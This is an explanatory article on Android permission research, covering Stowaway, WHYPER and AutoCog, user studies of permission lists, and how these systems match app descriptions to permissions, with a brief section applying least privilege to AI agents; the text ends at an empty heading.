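# Inferring needed permissions from app descriptions: mobile security research and its lessons for AI agents

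## Android permissions, app descriptions and the gap between them

An Android app must hold a permission, such as READ_CONTACTS, before it can use a protected resource of the phone. Its developer also writes an app store description that tells prospective users in ordinary language what the app is for. Between 2012 and 2018, security researchers built systems that estimate which permissions a description supports and report any others the app requests as unexplained. Some systems also compare the description with the app's behaviour. A similar problem now arises with AI agents, whose designers want to derive an agent's privileges from a user's typed request.

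### What a permission guards, and who approves it

Android runs every app in a sandbox under its own low-privilege user identity. An app can open only its own files until it obtains a permission to do more. Google's developer overview, *Permissions on Android*, divides the protected resources into restricted data, such as contact details, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. Apps reach both by calling operating system functions. A function that requires a particular permission is called a sensitive API (application programming interface). In most cases, the call goes from the app's process to a system process, which refuses it if the app lacks the permission. The check has to happen outside the app's process because, as *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) points out, an app can bypass any check in the library that runs inside its own process.

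A developer declares a permission in the manifest, a file that ships with the app. For the microphone, the line is `<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.RECORD_AUDIO" />`, which identifies the permission but gives no reason for it. How Android grants a permission depends on its risk. It grants normal permissions, such as the right to change the wallpaper, automatically at installation. It grants signature permissions only to apps signed with the same certificate as the operating system or app that defines the permission. The user decides whether to grant "dangerous" permissions, such as microphone access, which open up private data or control over the device.

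Up to Android 5.1, users decided only once, at installation, whether to grant an app's permissions. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 user study by Felt, Ha and colleagues, describes the two pages that the Android Market (now Google Play) showed for each app. The first page contained the description, reviews and screenshots. The second, which appeared after the user pressed "Download", listed the permissions, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel.

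Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved requests for dangerous permissions from install time to run time, so the user allows or denies them in a dialog while the app is running. Since Android 11, the dialog for location, microphone and camera has included the option "Only this time", and the system has withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that go unused for a few months. According to Google's *Request runtime permissions*, the dialog shows which permission an app is requesting but not why, so adding an explanation is up to the developer.

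Android 17 (McCullough, 2026, *Android 17 is here*) reduces the need for some broad permissions. An app that once had to request READ_CONTACTS, which gives access to the whole address book, can now open a contact picker instead. Google explains that the app then gets temporary access to only the contacts and fields the user selects. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) describes a similar button for one-time access to precise location. Developers of apps for Android 17 who still want the full contact list will have to justify the need in a declaration to the Play store, under a policy that Google (2026) announced in April and lists under 28 October 2026.

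### Description, manifest, code and expectation

A call recorder and a weather app can both request microphone access in their manifests. The call recorder's description says that it records calls, its code calls the audio functions, and its users expect it to record. The weather app's description mentions only forecasts and rain alerts. The microphone line is identical in both manifests, so someone who read only the manifests could not tell the proper request from the suspect one.

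There are four things to compare: the app's description, its manifest, its code and what the user expects. The manifest is the easiest to work with because it is a plain list, but it only shows what the app may ask for. The code determines what the app does. It includes third-party libraries, for instance to display advertising, and each library brings its own permission requirements. The description is marketing as much as documentation, and its writer can omit things or lie. User expectations are harder to determine because they differ from person to person and nobody writes them down. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues), an early system for matching sentences to permissions, used the description as a proxy for user expectations, while other researchers asked crowds of users directly.

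Suppose the weather app's description does not mention sound, but its manifest requests the microphone. The developer may have copied that line from another project, in which case the code never records anything. The app may have a voice search for city names that the developer did not think worth mentioning. Or the app may record in the background and send the audio to a third party. The description and the manifest are the same in all three cases, so a system that compares only those two will raise the same warning each time. The warning is a reason to look further, but it does not establish misconduct.

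A description can also mention a feature without showing whether the app needs a permission for it. A developer who writes "invite your friends" may read the address book directly, which requires a permission, or may open Android's own address book app and let the user choose a contact there, which requires none. Pandita and colleagues give this example and accept that a description can show that a permission would make sense, but that other methods have to determine whether the code needs it.

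Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a text mentions a need for the microphone, whether the software has that need, and whether anyone should grant the access. An honest description of a call recorder mentions the need, and the software probably has it. Whether to grant the access is still an open question, because recording a call without the other party's consent is illegal in some places, even if the developer clearly announces the feature.

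### Overprivilege is a different fault

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the rights its task requires. One way to break this principle is overprivilege, which means holding permissions that the program's code does not need. An analyst can find overprivilege without reading the app's description.

Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to find permissions that an app declares but doesn't need. They first had to work out which functions of Android 2.2 require which permissions, because the official documentation gave this for only 78 functions. They modified the operating system to log every permission check, ran automatically generated tests on it, and found 1,259 functions that trigger a check. Stowaway disassembles an app, lists the protected operations in its code, and uses these findings to look up the permissions they require. It treats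 any other permission declared in the app's manifest as unnecessary.

The researchers downloaded 940 apps in October 2010, most of them from the lists of popular free and paid apps. They examined 40 by hand and relied on Stowaway alone for the other 900. Stowaway reported unnecessary permissions in 323 of the 900, or 35.8%. That figure is probably somewhat high. In 105 apps, the code called some functions by name at runtime, a technique called reflection that Stowaway could not always follow, and the tool flagged more than half of those apps. It flagged 32.7% of the remaining 795, and the researchers estimated the true rate at about 30% after allowing for false alarms.

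Most of this overprivilege looks like carelessness. Of the overprivileged apps among the 795, 56% requested only one unnecessary permission. The researchers traced many cases to confusingly similar permission names, wrong advice on message boards, or permissions left behind after developers removed test code. Developers also commonly requested permissions for actions that another app would perform. Of the apps that declared the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture.

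An app is overprivileged if it declares permissions that its code doesn't need. A declared permission is unexplained if the app's description doesn't support it. An app advertised as a way to take and share photos may declare the camera permission when its code doesn't need it, which makes the app overprivileged even though the description explains the permission. The weather app's code needs the microphone for voice search, but its description doesn't support that, so the permission is unexplained even though the app needs it.

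This seriously limits how well this kind of code analysis can detect spying. A weather app that secretly records its user does call the audio functions, so its microphone permission is necessary by Stowaway's definition and the tool doesn't flag it. The permission is suspect because users don't expect a weather app to record them, and the app's code doesn't show what users expect.

### What users made of the permission list

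At the time, Apple had employees inspect each app before publication, as Pandita and colleagues note. Google instead showed Android users a list of the permissions an app requested and assumed they could tell whether those permissions were appropriate.

Felt, Ha and colleagues tested the assumption in the autumn of 2011 with an online survey of 308 Android users, whom they recruited through advertisements inside apps, and a laboratory study of 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area. In the survey, 17.5% said that they had looked at permissions when they last downloaded an app. Since people may overstate how careful they are, the researchers also watched. They asked the laboratory participants to find and install a coupon app on their own phones, did not mention permissions, and afterwards asked what had been on the page they had just passed. Four of 24 had looked at the list. Ten had not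 looked but knew of its existence, and ten had no idea that it was there. (The count leaves out one participant who had never installed an app unaided.)

Comprehension was poor too. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, drawn at random from a pool of eleven. Only 8 of the 302 who completed all three got them all right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. But participants in the laboratory study also did poorly. When they were asked to explain the permissions of an app they had recently used, their explanations were correct 39% of the time on average. When they were asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 were right, which is statistically no different from guessing.

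The wording caused part of the trouble. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought it allowed charges to their credit card as thought it allowed calls. The list did help a minority of users. Five of the 25 laboratory participants could describe in some detail an app they had refused because of its permissions, although two of those five could explain hardly any permissions correctly.

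These numbers come from small or self-selected samples and from an installation page that no longer exists in that form, so they do not measure how people respond to a current run-time dialog. But one complaint by Felt and colleagues still applies in part. Users could not tell from the list at installation which feature a permission served. A dialog at the moment of use supplies some of that context, but it is still up to the developer to explain why the app needs the permission. This was the argument for automating the judgement. Software could compare the description with the permissions once, for every user, and either point to the sentence that explains a permission or warn that there is none.

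### Precision and recall

How well such software works depends on its precision, the share of reported items that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct items that it reports.

Suppose a collection of descriptions contains 1,000 sentences, and human readers find a need for the microphone in 20 of them. A tool reports 16 sentences, 12 of which are among the readers' 20. Its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. Its accuracy, the share of all sentences it sorts correctly, is 98.8%, but that figure is misleading because a tool that reported nothing would score 98%.

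In the 40 apps that researchers checked by hand, Stowaway issued 42 warnings about unnecessary permissions, and 39 were correct, a precision of 93%. The researchers did not count the unnecessary permissions it missed, so its recall is unknown.

Stowaway reports faults, so a wrong report is a false alarm. A system that searches descriptions reports sentences that explain a permission, so its errors have the opposite effects. Low recall makes such a system tiresome, because when it misses an explanatory sentence, the user gets a needless warning about an innocent permission. Low precision makes it unsafe, because a wrongly reported sentence lets an unexplained permission pass without a warning.

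### The same question for AI agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by calling tools, which are functions that other software makes available, for example to search a mailbox, change a calendar entry or delete a file. An agent with constant access to every tool can do a great deal of damage if it misreads the request or follows an instruction that someone has planted in an e-mail. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should get only the tools that the present request requires. Some policy systems try to infer these from the user's request, much as the Android research infers permissions from the developer's description. Like descriptions, requests leave things out. The request "move Thursday's lunch with Ana to Friday and let her know" doesn't mention the address book or the mail account, but the agent will probably need both.

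## WHYPER: matching sentences to permissions through API documents

WHYPER (a play on "why permissions") is a program that searches an app's description for sentences that explain why the app needs a given permission. Pandita and colleagues, who presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2013, call these permission sentences. An app store could highlight them for users, or ask the developer to justify a permission if WHYPER finds no sentence explaining it.

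WHYPER analyses the grammar of each sentence and compares the result with a vocabulary from Android's API documents, the reference pages that describe the operating system's functions to programmers. It does this to tell apart sentences that a simpler keyword search would confuse. A search for "contact" would match "Contact me" followed by an e-mail address, which has nothing to do with the address book. It could also miss an offer to share something with friends by e-mail, which suggests a reason to read the address book.

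### From a description to a tree

WHYPER first splits app descriptions into sentences, which is harder than with most prose because developers write lists with stars, dashes or hearts in place of full stops. Its preprocessor treats many such symbols as sentence breaks, splits long enumerations into short sentences, and ignores dots that belong to decimals, ellipses or abbreviations such as "e.g.". It also joins the words of a name, such as "Google Maps", into one unit so that later steps do not analyse "maps" on its own.

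The Stanford Parser, a general-purpose program for analysing grammar, then labels each word in the sentences as a noun, verb and so on. It also links pairs of words by typed dependencies, which are named grammatical relations such as subject or possessor. Pandita and colleagues follow the sentence "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS", from a real description, through the whole system.

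WHYPER converts the dependencies into a tree that represents an expression in first-order logic, a notation in which predicates state relations between things. The things are the leaves of the tree, and the predicates are the nodes above them. In the example, the predicate "share" links the leaf "you" to the leaf "yoga exercise". For the possessive "your friends", WHYPER adds the predicate "owned", which does not appear in the sentence. The researchers wrote a template for each type of dependency to control this conversion.

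WHYPER looks for protected resources only among the leaves of the tree. In "displays user contacts", the word "contacts" is a leaf, so it can count as a resource. In "contact me", the word "contact" is a predicate that applies to "me", so it does not count.

### The semantic graph and the matching rule

WHYPER has a semantic graph for each permission. The graph lists the resource that the permission protects, the smaller resources within it, and the actions software can perform on each. Pandita and colleagues derived the graphs from the API documents. For READ_CONTACTS, they used an existing map of Android's permissions to find the relevant class, `ContactsContract.Contacts`. They took the resource "contacts" from the class's name, with "address book" as an alternative. They took smaller resources such as number, email, location, birthday and anniversary from its variables, and actions such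 as insert, update and delete from its functions.

The researchers justify taking vocabulary from API documents by arguing that most phone apps are thin clients that do little computing of their own, so the platform's functions should cover most of the features described. They call their method systematic and potentially automatable, which means people still did part of the work.

The matching algorithm takes a sentence's tree and a permission's graph and proceeds as follows:

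1. It searches the leaves for the name of the resource or a synonym.
2. From that leaf it climbs towards the root and compares the predicates on the way with the actions in the graph, again allowing synonyms. A single match makes the sentence a permission sentence.
3. If it finds no match, it repeats the first two steps for each subordinate resource.
4. It then stops, even if a subordinate resource has subordinate resources of its own. Pandita and colleagues imposed this limit of one level to hold down the number of false positives.

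Synonyms come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WHYPER also reduces words to their base forms, so that "sharing" counts as "share".

In the yoga sentence, no leaf matches "contacts" or "address book", so the algorithm calls itself once for each subordinate resource. The graph for "email" finds a matching leaf in the tree. The predicate above that leaf, "share", is close in WordNet to "send", one of the actions the graph lists for "email". WHYPER therefore reports the sentence as a permission sentence for READ_CONTACTS.

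Human readers reach the same conclusion because they infer that the app will look up the friends' addresses. WHYPER reaches it by matching the word "email", which is in the graph because a contact record has an email field, although in the sentence email is a means of delivery. Under the printed rule, "send us your feedback by email" should also pass, even though it gives no reason to read anyone's address book. WHYPER made few false reports for this permission, so such sentences must have been rare, or the program must have been better at excluding them than the printed rule would make it.

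### What the evaluation measured

Pandita and colleagues used a snapshot of Google Play, downloaded in January 2012, of the 500 most popular free apps in each category. Of its 16,001 apps, 2,327 declared READ_CONTACTS, READ_CALENDAR or RECORD_AUDIO. The researchers drew 200 apps at random for each permission and kept the 581 whose descriptions were in English. They chose these permissions because users understand an address book, a calendar and a microphone, and because developers ought to explain access to them, so the test was a favourable one for WHYPER.

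WHYPER divided the descriptions into 9,953 sentences. Three of the paper's authors labelled them by hand, with at least two labelling each sentence, and then discussed their labels. A sentence counted as a permission sentence if at least two of them agreed that it described the need for the permission. The paper gives no figure for how often they disagreed before the discussion, and the labels used to judge the system came from people who had designed it.

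| Permission | Apps | Sentences | Permission sentences | Reported by WHYPER | Correct reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 190 | 3,379 | 235 | 204 | 186 | 91.2% | 79.1% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 191 | 2,752 | 283 | 288 | 241 | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 200 | 3,822 | 245 | 259 | 195 | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| All three | 581 | 9,953 | 763 | 751 | 622 | 82.8% | 81.5% |

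The percentages in this table are calculated from the counts. Pandita and colleagues give the precision for RECORD_AUDIO as 75.9%, but 195 correct reports out of 259 is 75.3%. This is the lowest precision of the three permissions, with about one report in four wrong.

Pandita and colleagues report an overall precision of 82.8% and recall of 81.5%. They label both as column averages, but the figures are pooled across the three permissions. Of WHYPER's 751 reports, 622 were correct, and there were 763 permission sentences to find. Averaging the results for each permission would give 83.4% and 81.3%. The summary at the end of their evaluation gives 80.1% and 78.6%, without explanation. The first pair is the better one to use because it matches the published counts. The reported accuracy is 97.3%, while a program that never reported anything would score 92.3%.

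All these figures are for sentences, but a warning applies to a whole app. If a description contains three permission sentences and WHYPER misses two, the user still gets the right answer. Counted by app, WHYPER missed at least one permission sentence in 86 of the 581 apps and reported at least one false one in 109. So at most 15% of the apps would have triggered a needless warning, and at most 19% would have lacked a warning they needed. The true rates are probably lower, but they can't be calculated from the published counts.

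### The comparison with keyword search

The researchers compared WHYPER with a keyword search on the same descriptions. WHYPER's precision was 41.6 percentage points higher and its recall 1.2 points lower, though the paper also gives the precision gain as 46.0 and 40 points. For READ_CONTACTS, the keyword search wrongly flagged 265 sentences and WHYPER 18. For RECORD_AUDIO, the keyword search wrongly flagged 338 and WHYPER 64.

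Grammatical analysis helped WHYPER avoid some of the keyword search's false matches. One app promised help with "learning numbers", and "number" was a keyword for READ_CONTACTS. WHYPER also found "number" in its graph for contacts, but it rejected the sentence because learning is not an action that software performs on a phone number. Another developer invited readers to visit the website of "Checkmark Calendar". WHYPER recognised the phrase as a name rather than a reference to the user's calendar.

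The keyword baseline was weak, though. Its keywords for READ_CONTACTS were "contact", "data", "number", "name" and "email", and those for READ_CALENDAR included "date", "day" and "year". Words as common as "data" and "day" are bound to produce false reports, so part of the 42-point gap reflects the choice of keywords. *Understanding the Inconsistencies between Text Descriptions and the Use of Privacy-sensitive Resources*, by Watanabe, Akiyama and colleagues, returned to the keyword approach with ACODE, a system that combines it with an analysis of the app's code. According to *Attention* (Alecakir, Can and Sen, 2021), ACODE beat WHYPER's keyword baseline and performed comparably to WHYPER itself.

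The small loss in recall comes entirely from the microphone permission, RECORD_AUDIO, for which WHYPER's recall was 6.6 points lower than the keyword search's. Its recall was 1.3 points higher for contacts and 1.5 points higher for the calendar.

### Why WHYPER makes mistakes

Most of the false reports came from loose synonyms. One description contained the sentence "You can now turn recordings into ringtones." The app makes ringtones from existing sounds, so this function does not require the microphone. WHYPER correctly identified "recordings" as a resource and "turn" as the action. It then compared "turn" with "start", which the API documents list as an action for recordings, and the two verbs scored 93.3% similar on the WordNet-based measure. The verbs have similar meanings in "turn on the engine" and "start the engine", but not in this description. Pandita and colleagues suggest using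 a domain-specific dictionary of synonyms.

WHYPER also missed sentences that take knowledge of the world to understand. Another app's description included the sentence "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle". A reader can infer that the app has to listen for the sound of blowing. WHYPER recognised the microphone and the action, but it missed the sentence because nothing in the API documents connects blowing with recording.

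As a quick fix, the researchers looked through the missed sentences for RECORD_AUDIO and added two pairs to the graph, "microphone" with "blow into" and "call" with "record". WHYPER's recall for the microphone went from 6.6 points below the keyword search to 0.6 above it, which corresponds to finding about 18 of the 50 missed sentences. They rightly left this improvement out of their main results, because they had chosen the pairs by looking at the test data. The improvement suggests that a few common phrases accounted for much of the lost recall. *User Expectations in Mobile App Security* (Xie, 2016), a set of slides by one of WHYPER's authors, proposes finding such phrases automatically in user comments and forums.

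Faulty parsing caused both kinds of error. On well-written news articles, grammar software of the time labelled about 97% of words correctly and found about 90% of phrases and clauses, but app descriptions are rougher. WHYPER missed a sentence about a pregnancy calendar because the user's appointments came after many badly punctuated clauses. In another description, the preprocessor failed to split a long list of voice commands, so WHYPER treated it as a single sentence and missed the fragment "Add reminder".

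Some disagreements between WHYPER and the labels may be due to the labels. For example, Pandita and colleagues count as a false positive a sentence that promises to synchronise Outlook contacts, calendar and tasks with Android phones. They attribute the error to the parser, but many readers would see the sentence as a good reason for an app to access the calendar.

### Developers who lie

Pandita and colleagues designed WHYPER mainly for relatively benign apps that intrude on privacy. It can also expose crude malware, such as an app that requests permission to send text messages, never mentions texting in its description, and runs up premium-rate charges. It offers some defence against developers who fill a description with search terms, because a list of nouns contains no action to match. WHYPER does not try to detect false descriptions and has no way to check whether a description is true.

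The researchers answer that lying is risky for the developer. They assume that someone who reads the description before installing the app will find a sentence about an unexpected function out of place. They also say that a false claim can justify removing the app from the store and might even lead to criminal prosecution.

This works against clumsy lies. If a torch app's description announced that it records conversations, many readers would presumably not install it. But the developer chooses the sentence, and Watanabe and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to write descriptions that attract users. Suppose a weather app requests access to the address book for no good reason. "Share the forecast with your friends via email and SMS" should pass WHYPER's test just as the yoga sentence does, and nobody would find it odd in a weather app. If the app has a share button that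 opens the phone's own mail program, the sentence is even true, so the store has no false claim to punish, although the app doesn't need READ_CONTACTS.

The assumption about readers is also optimistic, because users have to know what a permission allows to notice that a claim is out of place. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that only 6.1% of survey respondents could accurately infer what Android's and Apple's permission groups cover from the systems' dialogs. They also cite earlier research in which a significant proportion of run-time explanations mentioned only basic permissions although the app requested more.

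Skilful wording can make matters worse. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) tested explanations for permission requests with 960 participants and found that phrasing alone significantly changed people's decisions. One version requested the camera so that the app would "work correctly". A longer version said that the app could not scan documents without it and promised not to collect or transfer personal data. Participants were more likely to grant access after the longer version, and felt better informed and more in control. The study tested messages inside apps, and people may read store descriptions differently. Still, users can't verify such a promise when deciding, and a dishonest developer can copy it word for word.

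A malicious app can have an accurate description if its advertised function needs the permission it abuses. Pandita and colleagues concede that a voice notes app could eavesdrop even though its description fully explains why it needs the microphone. The security company ESET (2023) found a real case on Google Play. iRecorder, a screen recorder, appeared in the store in September 2021 without malicious code. An update, most likely the August 2022 version, added code that recorded sound through the microphone and uploaded it to an attacker's server. During ESET's analysis, the server sent instructions to record for 60 seconds every 15 minutes. The app could also steal documents, images and other files.

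By March 2023, iRecorder had more than 50,000 installs. A screen recorder has reason to record audio and store files, so the spying needed no additional permissions. People who had installed the clean version got the malicious code through an update without approving anything. As long as the description said that the app recorded sound with the screen, WHYPER would have had no basis for flagging the microphone permission before or after that update.

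Neither part of the researchers' answer helps in a case like this. The description needed no odd sentence, and Google removed the app because ESET had identified its code as malicious. ESET says developers rarely publish a legitimate app and then add malicious code almost a year later, and it could not determine whether the developer or someone else made the change. The case therefore does not show how common the method is.

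The threat of removal also depends on someone discovering that a description is false, and Alecakir and colleagues wrote in 2021 that app stores did not check descriptions for accuracy. Pandita and colleagues suggested that more advanced versions of WHYPER could use the results of code analysis, which would supply some of the evidence needed to detect false descriptions.

Xie takes malicious developers more seriously in slides from 2016. Under the heading "Not All Malware Developers Are 'Dumb' or 'Lazy'", Xie shows an app that sends a text message when the user presses a button. It also sends messages when the phone's signal strength changes between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when the user is unlikely to notice. Both actions use the same permission, so a sentence that explains one also covers the other. Xie proposes looking at the circumstances in which an app performs a sensitive action.

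WHYPER looks more convincing as a tool for triage. In *Improving Mobile Application Security via Bridging User Expectations and Application Behaviors*, a short account of their work, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2014) describe its goal as finding mismatches for users or app reviewers to inspect, and they call the description "just a starting point". But a description that explains a permission is weak evidence that the app is safe.

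### Permissions that descriptions leave out

Pandita and colleagues did not expect WHYPER to work for the Internet permission and did not test it on that permission. Nearly all smartphone apps go online, and developers rarely think this needs explaining.

The method is also hard to apply to the Internet permission. A semantic graph needs a resource that developers name in their descriptions and actions that they connect with it. Contacts, for example, have numbers, addresses and birthdays. Forecasts, chats, maps and advertisements all involve an Internet connection, but their descriptions share no particular noun or verb. With a graph limited to words like "Internet" and "network", WHYPER would miss most of them and warn about almost every app, while a graph that included everything an app can send or download would match almost every description, so WHYPER would hardly ever warn.

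This gap is serious because much of the harm in spying comes from sending the data away. Two screen recorders can have the same microphone permission and the same description explaining it, even if one only saves sound on the phone and the other also uploads it to a stranger.

Pandita and colleagues expected a large number of warnings for location and phone identifiers, many of them justified, because earlier research had shown that many apps leaked this data without the user's knowledge. They thought developers who use location for advertising or analytics should say so in the description, but they advised stores to begin with less contentious permissions and see how developers reacted. They also predicted, again without testing it, that results for text messages, phone calls, call logs, browser history and Bluetooth would be similar to those for the three permissions in their experiment.

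Extending WHYPER to more permissions also requires more graphs, and the API documents don't always contain enough material to build them. Alecakir and colleagues report that the designers of AutoCog, a later system that outperformed WHYPER, objected that some permissions have no related API documents, and that for others the documents provide only part of the vocabulary developers use.

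## AutoCog and its successors: learning the link from app stores

Many banking apps let customers deposit a cheque by photographing it, so their descriptions mention depositing cheques and their manifests request the camera. Nothing in Android's API documents connects the two. *AutoCog* (Qu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) looked for such connections in the app store instead. If apps whose descriptions mention depositing cheques request the camera much more often than other apps do, AutoCog treats the phrase as a sign that an app needs the camera.

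Qu and colleagues collected the descriptions and declared permissions of 37,845 apps from Google Play in August 2013, and AutoCog learned the links between descriptions and permissions from this data. Unlike WHYPER, it does not need anyone to build a semantic graph for each permission. For a new app, AutoCog marks the sentences that support a declared permission and reports any declared permission without such a sentence as questionable. The researchers call the property they measure description-to-permission fidelity, meaning how well one can infer an app's declared permissions from its description.

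### From sentences to phrase pairs

AutoCog splits a description into sentences and analyses their grammar with the Stanford Parser, as WHYPER does. It then pairs each noun phrase with a grammatically linked verb, noun phrase or possessive. From the sentence "Search for a place near your location as well as on our interactive maps", it extracts six pairs, including "search" with "place" and "your" with "location". Pairs of nouns are useful because developers often write in fragments. WHYPER missed "5 calendar views" because it searched for a verb and the parser labels "views" as a noun. AutoCog pairs "view" with "calendar" instead.

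Developers also use different words for the same thing. To group similar noun phrases, AutoCog uses Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA), a method of comparing texts through Wikipedia. ESA turns each phrase into a vector with one number per Wikipedia article, which measures how strongly the phrase's words are associated with that article. The similarity of two phrases is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. "Map" scores 0.96 with "map view" and 0.89 with "interactive map". AutoCog treats two noun phrases as related if they score above 0.67.

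ESA can compare whole phrases, whereas WHYPER's dictionary, WordNet, is limited to individual words. This helped with the sentence "Saving event attendance status now works on Android 4.0". WHYPER matched "event" with "save" and wrongly classified the app as reading the calendar, while AutoCog distinguished "event attendance status" from "event".

Comparing every phrase with every other would have taken too long, so for the learning stage the researchers kept only phrases of one or two words that occurred in more than 15 descriptions. This left 9,428 of about 300,000 phrases. A rarer phrase in a new description can still count if it resembles one of these.

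### Scoring a phrase

The word "game" appears alongside every kind of permission because so many apps are games. AutoCog therefore checks whether a phrase and a permission occur together more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. It starts with three totals over the training apps:

- MP covers apps that declare the permission and whose descriptions contain the phrase or a related one.
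- MMP covers apps that do not declare the permission, although their descriptions contain the phrase or a related one.
- MMNP covers apps that declare the permission and whose descriptions contain neither.

An app adds 1 to MP or MMP if its description contains the phrase itself. If the description contains only related phrases, the app adds the highest of their ESA scores, such as 0.8. AutoCog then calculates two shares:

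`PR = MP / (MP + MMP)`

`NPR = MP / (MP + MMNP)`

PR is the share of apps with the phrase that declare the permission, and NPR is the share of apps with the permission that use the phrase. AutoCog compares each share with an average. AVGPR is the share of all training apps that declare the permission, and AVGNP is the share of all descriptions that contain the phrase, with related phrases weighted as before. The gains over these averages are:

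`INCPR = (PR − AVGPR) / AVGPR`

`INCNP = (NPR − AVGNP) / AVGNP`

The phrase's final score, Q, is the harmonic mean of the two gains, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

`Q = 2 × INCPR × INCNP / (INCPR + INCNP)`

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 training apps declare the microphone permission. The phrase is "voice memo", and its only related phrase is "voice note", with an ESA score of 0.8.

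| Description contains (invented numbers) | Apps with the microphone permission | Apps without it |
|---|---|---|
| "voice memo" | 32 | 8 |
| only "voice note" | 20 | 5 |
| neither | 48 | 887 |

MP is 32 + 20 × 0.8 = 48, MMP is 8 + 5 × 0.8 = 12, and MMNP is 48. PR is 48/60 = 0.8 and the average is 0.1, so INCPR is 7. NPR is 48/96 = 0.5 and the average is 60/1,000 = 0.06, so INCNP is about 7.3. Q, the harmonic mean of the two gains, is about 7.2.

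Now suppose 300 descriptions contain "game" and 24 of those apps declare the microphone permission. PR is 0.08, below the average of 0.1, so the gain is negative and AutoCog discards the phrase for this permission.

The two gains for "voice memo" are close because they measure nearly the same thing. For a phrase with no related phrases, both equal the number of apps with both the phrase and the permission, divided by the number expected by chance, minus one. The gains differ only because related phrases get fractional weights, so the harmonic mean adds little to either gain alone.

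### From phrases to a decision

For each permission, AutoCog keeps the 500 noun phrases with the highest Q. A noun phrase alone is still a poor guide, because a description may mention Google Maps only as an example of another app the user has open. AutoCog therefore checks the training descriptions for pairs that contain each noun phrase or a related one. It keeps a pair if enough descriptions contain it and a large enough share of the apps they describe declare the permission. For the microphone, it requires more than three descriptions and more than 80% of the apps.

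The resulting list links "deposit" and "check" to the camera and "find" and "branch atm" to location. It also links "blow" and "microphone" to recording, so AutoCog recognises the sentence WHYPER missed about blowing out a candle.

To check a new app, AutoCog compares the pairs in the description with those on its list. A sentence supports a permission if it contains a pair whose ESA scores against a listed pair are above 0.67 for the noun phrases and above 0.8 for the other halves.

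The rule for keeping pairs is weak for very common permissions. A pair had to appear in at least ten descriptions, and more than 87% of those apps had to declare the permission. In the training data, 80.3% of apps declared the permission to write to external storage. If ten apps mention something unrelated to storage, there is therefore about a 38% chance that at least nine of them declare this permission, which is enough to keep the pair. The earlier selection of noun phrases may remove some of these accidental pairs.

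### Agreement with human readers

Qu and colleagues tested AutoCog on 1,785 descriptions and 11 permissions. For contacts, the calendar and the microphone, they used WHYPER's published labels. For each of the others, they randomly chose 150 apps that requested the permission and asked three people who had not written the paper to read the descriptions. A description counted as explaining a permission if at least two readers could infer the permission from one of its sentences.

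The evaluation therefore compared AutoCog's results with what people understood from the text, and did not check whether the app's code used the permission. By this measure, AutoCog's precision was 92.6% and its recall was 92.0%. The percentages in the table are from the paper, and the second column shows how often the readers found support.

| Permission | Descriptions with support | AutoCog precision | AutoCog recall | WHYPER precision | WHYPER recall |
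|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | 38.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION | 40.7% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 50.8% |
| ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION | 35.3% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 52.8% |
| GET_ACCOUNTS | 26.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 23.1% |
| RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED | 37.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% | no result | no result |
| CAMERA | 48.7% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 86.7% | 35.6% |
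| READ_CONTACTS | 56.8% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 64.0% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| WRITE_SETTINGS | 44.7% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 71.1% | 88.1% |
| WRITE_CONTACTS | 42.0% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 43.6% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% | 91.8% |
| All tested | | 92.6% | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |

WHYPER could handle only ten of the permissions because RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED, which lets an app start when the phone boots, has no associated API functions. WHYPER's figures here differ from those in its own evaluation because this test counts whole descriptions instead of sentences.

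The gap in recall between WHYPER and AutoCog was smaller on the three permissions that Pandita and colleagues had studied than it was overall. Pooling the published counts for those three gives WHYPER a recall of 84.7% and AutoCog 91.9%. For the other seven permissions that both systems could handle, WHYPER's recall falls to 52.4%, while AutoCog's is 92.3%. AutoCog's main advantage was that it worked on more permissions. However, Qu and colleagues had to build WHYPER's vocabulary for those seven themselves. They followed the published method and confirmed their understanding of it with Pandita's team, but a different team might have chosen better words.

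AutoCog's reported figures may be slightly too favorable. The researchers chose the two matching thresholds by trying out values, apparently on the test descriptions, and for each permission they adjusted the rule for which pairs to keep.

AutoCog's errors reflect its reliance on how often wording and permissions occurred together in its training apps. It missed "Ability to navigate to a Contact if that Contact has address", which WHYPER recognised, because too few training apps combined "navigate" with "contact". It wrongly accepted "Set recordings as ringtone" as a reason to use the microphone because quite a few training apps with related wording also requested the microphone. WHYPER had made a similar mistake because of a loose synonym.

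### How much descriptions leave out

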